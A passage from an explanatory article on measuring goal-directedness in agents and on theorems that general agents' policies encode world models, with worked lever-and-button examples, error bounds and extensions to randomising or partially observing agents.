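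MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations where researchers observed it. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would have scored the same.

The two measures can score the same behaviour differently. Suppose one mouse always smells where the cheese is but goes the wrong way 20% of the time, and another always follows its sense of smell, which is wrong 20% of the time. Both reach the cheese 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random movement. Under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, the first mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and the second scores 1. MEG is 0.19 for both if the model includes only the position of the cheese. If the model also includes what each mouse smells, the second mouse's MEG rises to 0.69.

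*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues from cases like these that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In one example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so nobody could tell whether it was pursuing the black hole or moving at random. In another, two mice respond to each other's moves, and calculating what each should do quickly becomes intractable. The paper concludes that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that an agent may be goal-directed even when that evidence is missing.

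### Many goals in one environment

Success is much better evidence when an agent achieves many different goals in the same environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's policy contains a world model and shows how to extract it.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent fully observes the state and also receives a goal. It always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

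A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. It may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The goal depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy:

chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance

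For every goal up to depth n, the agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 has to achieve it at least 40% of the time. If the best policy always succeeds, the same agent has to succeed at least 80% of the time.

Theorem 1 is about the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's policy alone, a researcher can calculate an estimate of p whose error is at most

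√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this bound for p = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

When the true probability is 0.5, an error bound of 0.71 rules nothing out, because every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value. For an agent with δ = 0 at depth 101, the bound narrows the range to between 0.43 and 0.57. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must also encode an accurate model if it can do so for deep enough goals.

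The theorem allows larger relative errors for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times p, so an agent can meet the condition without having learned that the event happens.

### Reading a probability off either-or goals

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability p, and that the agent can always return and pull it again. A researcher sets a goal with two alternatives:

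- Press the red button first, and then have the hatch open at most k times in 50 pulls.
- Press the blue button first, and then have the hatch open more than k times in 50 pulls.

The first press commits the agent to one alternative, so the researcher needs to observe only that press. If p = 0.5 and k = 24, the hatch opens at most 24 times with probability 44% and more than 24 times with probability 56%, so the best agent presses blue. At k = 25 the two probabilities swap, and it presses red. The researcher raises k from 0, sees the agent switch at 25, and estimates p as 25/50 = 0.5. If p were 0.3, the agent would switch at 15.

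Each pull involves two subgoals, one for reaching and pulling the lever and one for the result. The first button press adds one more, so 50 pulls make a goal of depth 2 × 50 + 1 = 101.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative if that is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, so the estimate would be between 0.46 and 0.54. The error is well within the theorem's bound of 0.10.

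An agent that knew nothing about the lever couldn't pass such a test in every possible world. If it pressed red at k = 25, it would succeed more than 99% of the time with p = 0.3 but less than 1% of the time with p = 0.7. No single choice works in both worlds, so a policy that chooses well must depend on p.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But all the agents planned with a model they had learned, so the experiment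 shows only that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It does not show that model-free training produces one.

### Goals for the next step only

Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve at the next step. Such an agent needs no model of this kind, and nobody can work out any transition probability from its policy.

Suppose the goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step, and two doors lead there with probabilities of 60% and 50%. An optimal agent takes the first door. It would also do so if the probabilities were 99% and 1%, so its choice shows at most which door is better. The doors might even be equally good, since either choice would then be optimal whatever their shared probability. The proof generalises this to any policy that is optimal for immediate goals. Such a policy would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same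 effects, and in that world p could be anything from 0 to 1.

The lever goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare p with a known number. To choose between at most 15 and more than 15 openings in 50 pulls, it has to know roughly whether p is below or above 0.3. Knowing that the lever works better than some other lever wouldn't help.

### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

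Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, and it may not be able to observe the state. With N pulls of the lever, the new bound is

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For p = 0.5, δ = 0 and 50 pulls, this is 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The result also requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, then carries out its choice as well as possible, succeeds half the time, whatever p and k are. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this agent always does at least half as well as the best one, even though its choices contain no information about the lever.

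The result for hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which might never know that it has reached the lever. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever 50 times, so it needs knowledge only to choose which button to press first. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The theorem also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state.

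Cifuentes also simplified the goals. With 50 pulls, the original either-or goal covers all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible sequences of results. The new goals need only two sequences, such as "the hatch opens on the next pull, or it stays shut on the next three". An optimal agent chooses the first if p ≥ (1 − p)³, that is, when p is at least about 0.32. Varying the two lengths narrows the estimate further.

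### Agents that are good at only some goals

Few agents come close to the best possible result on every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent can't do so at every depth if it follows fixed rules based on the current state and the goal and is even slightly worse than optimal. For any δ below 1, such an agent does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound over the stages of a deep goal, just as small error rates do over the steps of a long plan.

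This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance, but it does limit how often the theorem will apply. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best achievable result depends only on that transition. If the agent does well enough on them, its choices determine that probability to within

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.5 and n = 50 trials, this is about 0.01 for δ = 0 and 0.04 for δ = 0.1. An agent could pass for the few steps that matter most, such as logging in to a website, and still have a completely wrong model of pages it never uses. For transitions that don't pass, they prove that the agent's behaviour isn't enough to determine an accurate model. Their procedure also compares its result with the true transition probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

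### From a world model to planning

A high success rate on one goal doesn't meet the conditions of any of these theorems. The replaying agent always reaches the exit, but if we asked it to walk down to the key and then back to the start, it would make the same ten moves and fail. An agent with a short effective horizon may need only stored values for a single reward, which may not help with any other goal.

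Success on thousands of goals may not be enough either if all the goals are shallow. The taxi models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest paths produced valid routes between nearly all new pairs of places, yet they had no reliable map. "Eventually reach this intersection" is a goal of depth 1, for which Theorem 1 gives no useful bound, and Theorem 2 covers only goals for the next step.

Most benchmarks also lack the information needed to calculate δ. If an agent passes 60% of tasks, δ could be zero or 0.4, depending on whether the best possible policy would pass 60% or 100%. Many tasks also violate the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Some pushes in Sokoban can't be undone, and on the key-and-door grid the agent can't put the key back.

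An agent can meet every condition without planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A table could store the right button for every lever and every k, and a researcher could read the probabilities off it just as well. The 20-state environments in their experiment have 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 51 values of k for each, the table would need about 100,000 entries, which is small for a modern network.

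How researchers choose the goals therefore matters as much as how many the agent achieves. An agent trained on all 100,000 choices could have memorised them. If it has to combine familiar steps into long goals it has never seen, memorisation is much less plausible, though the agent could still be following a general rule. To find out whether it works out consequences when it acts, researchers would need evidence from inside the network, as Arghal and colleagues also argue.
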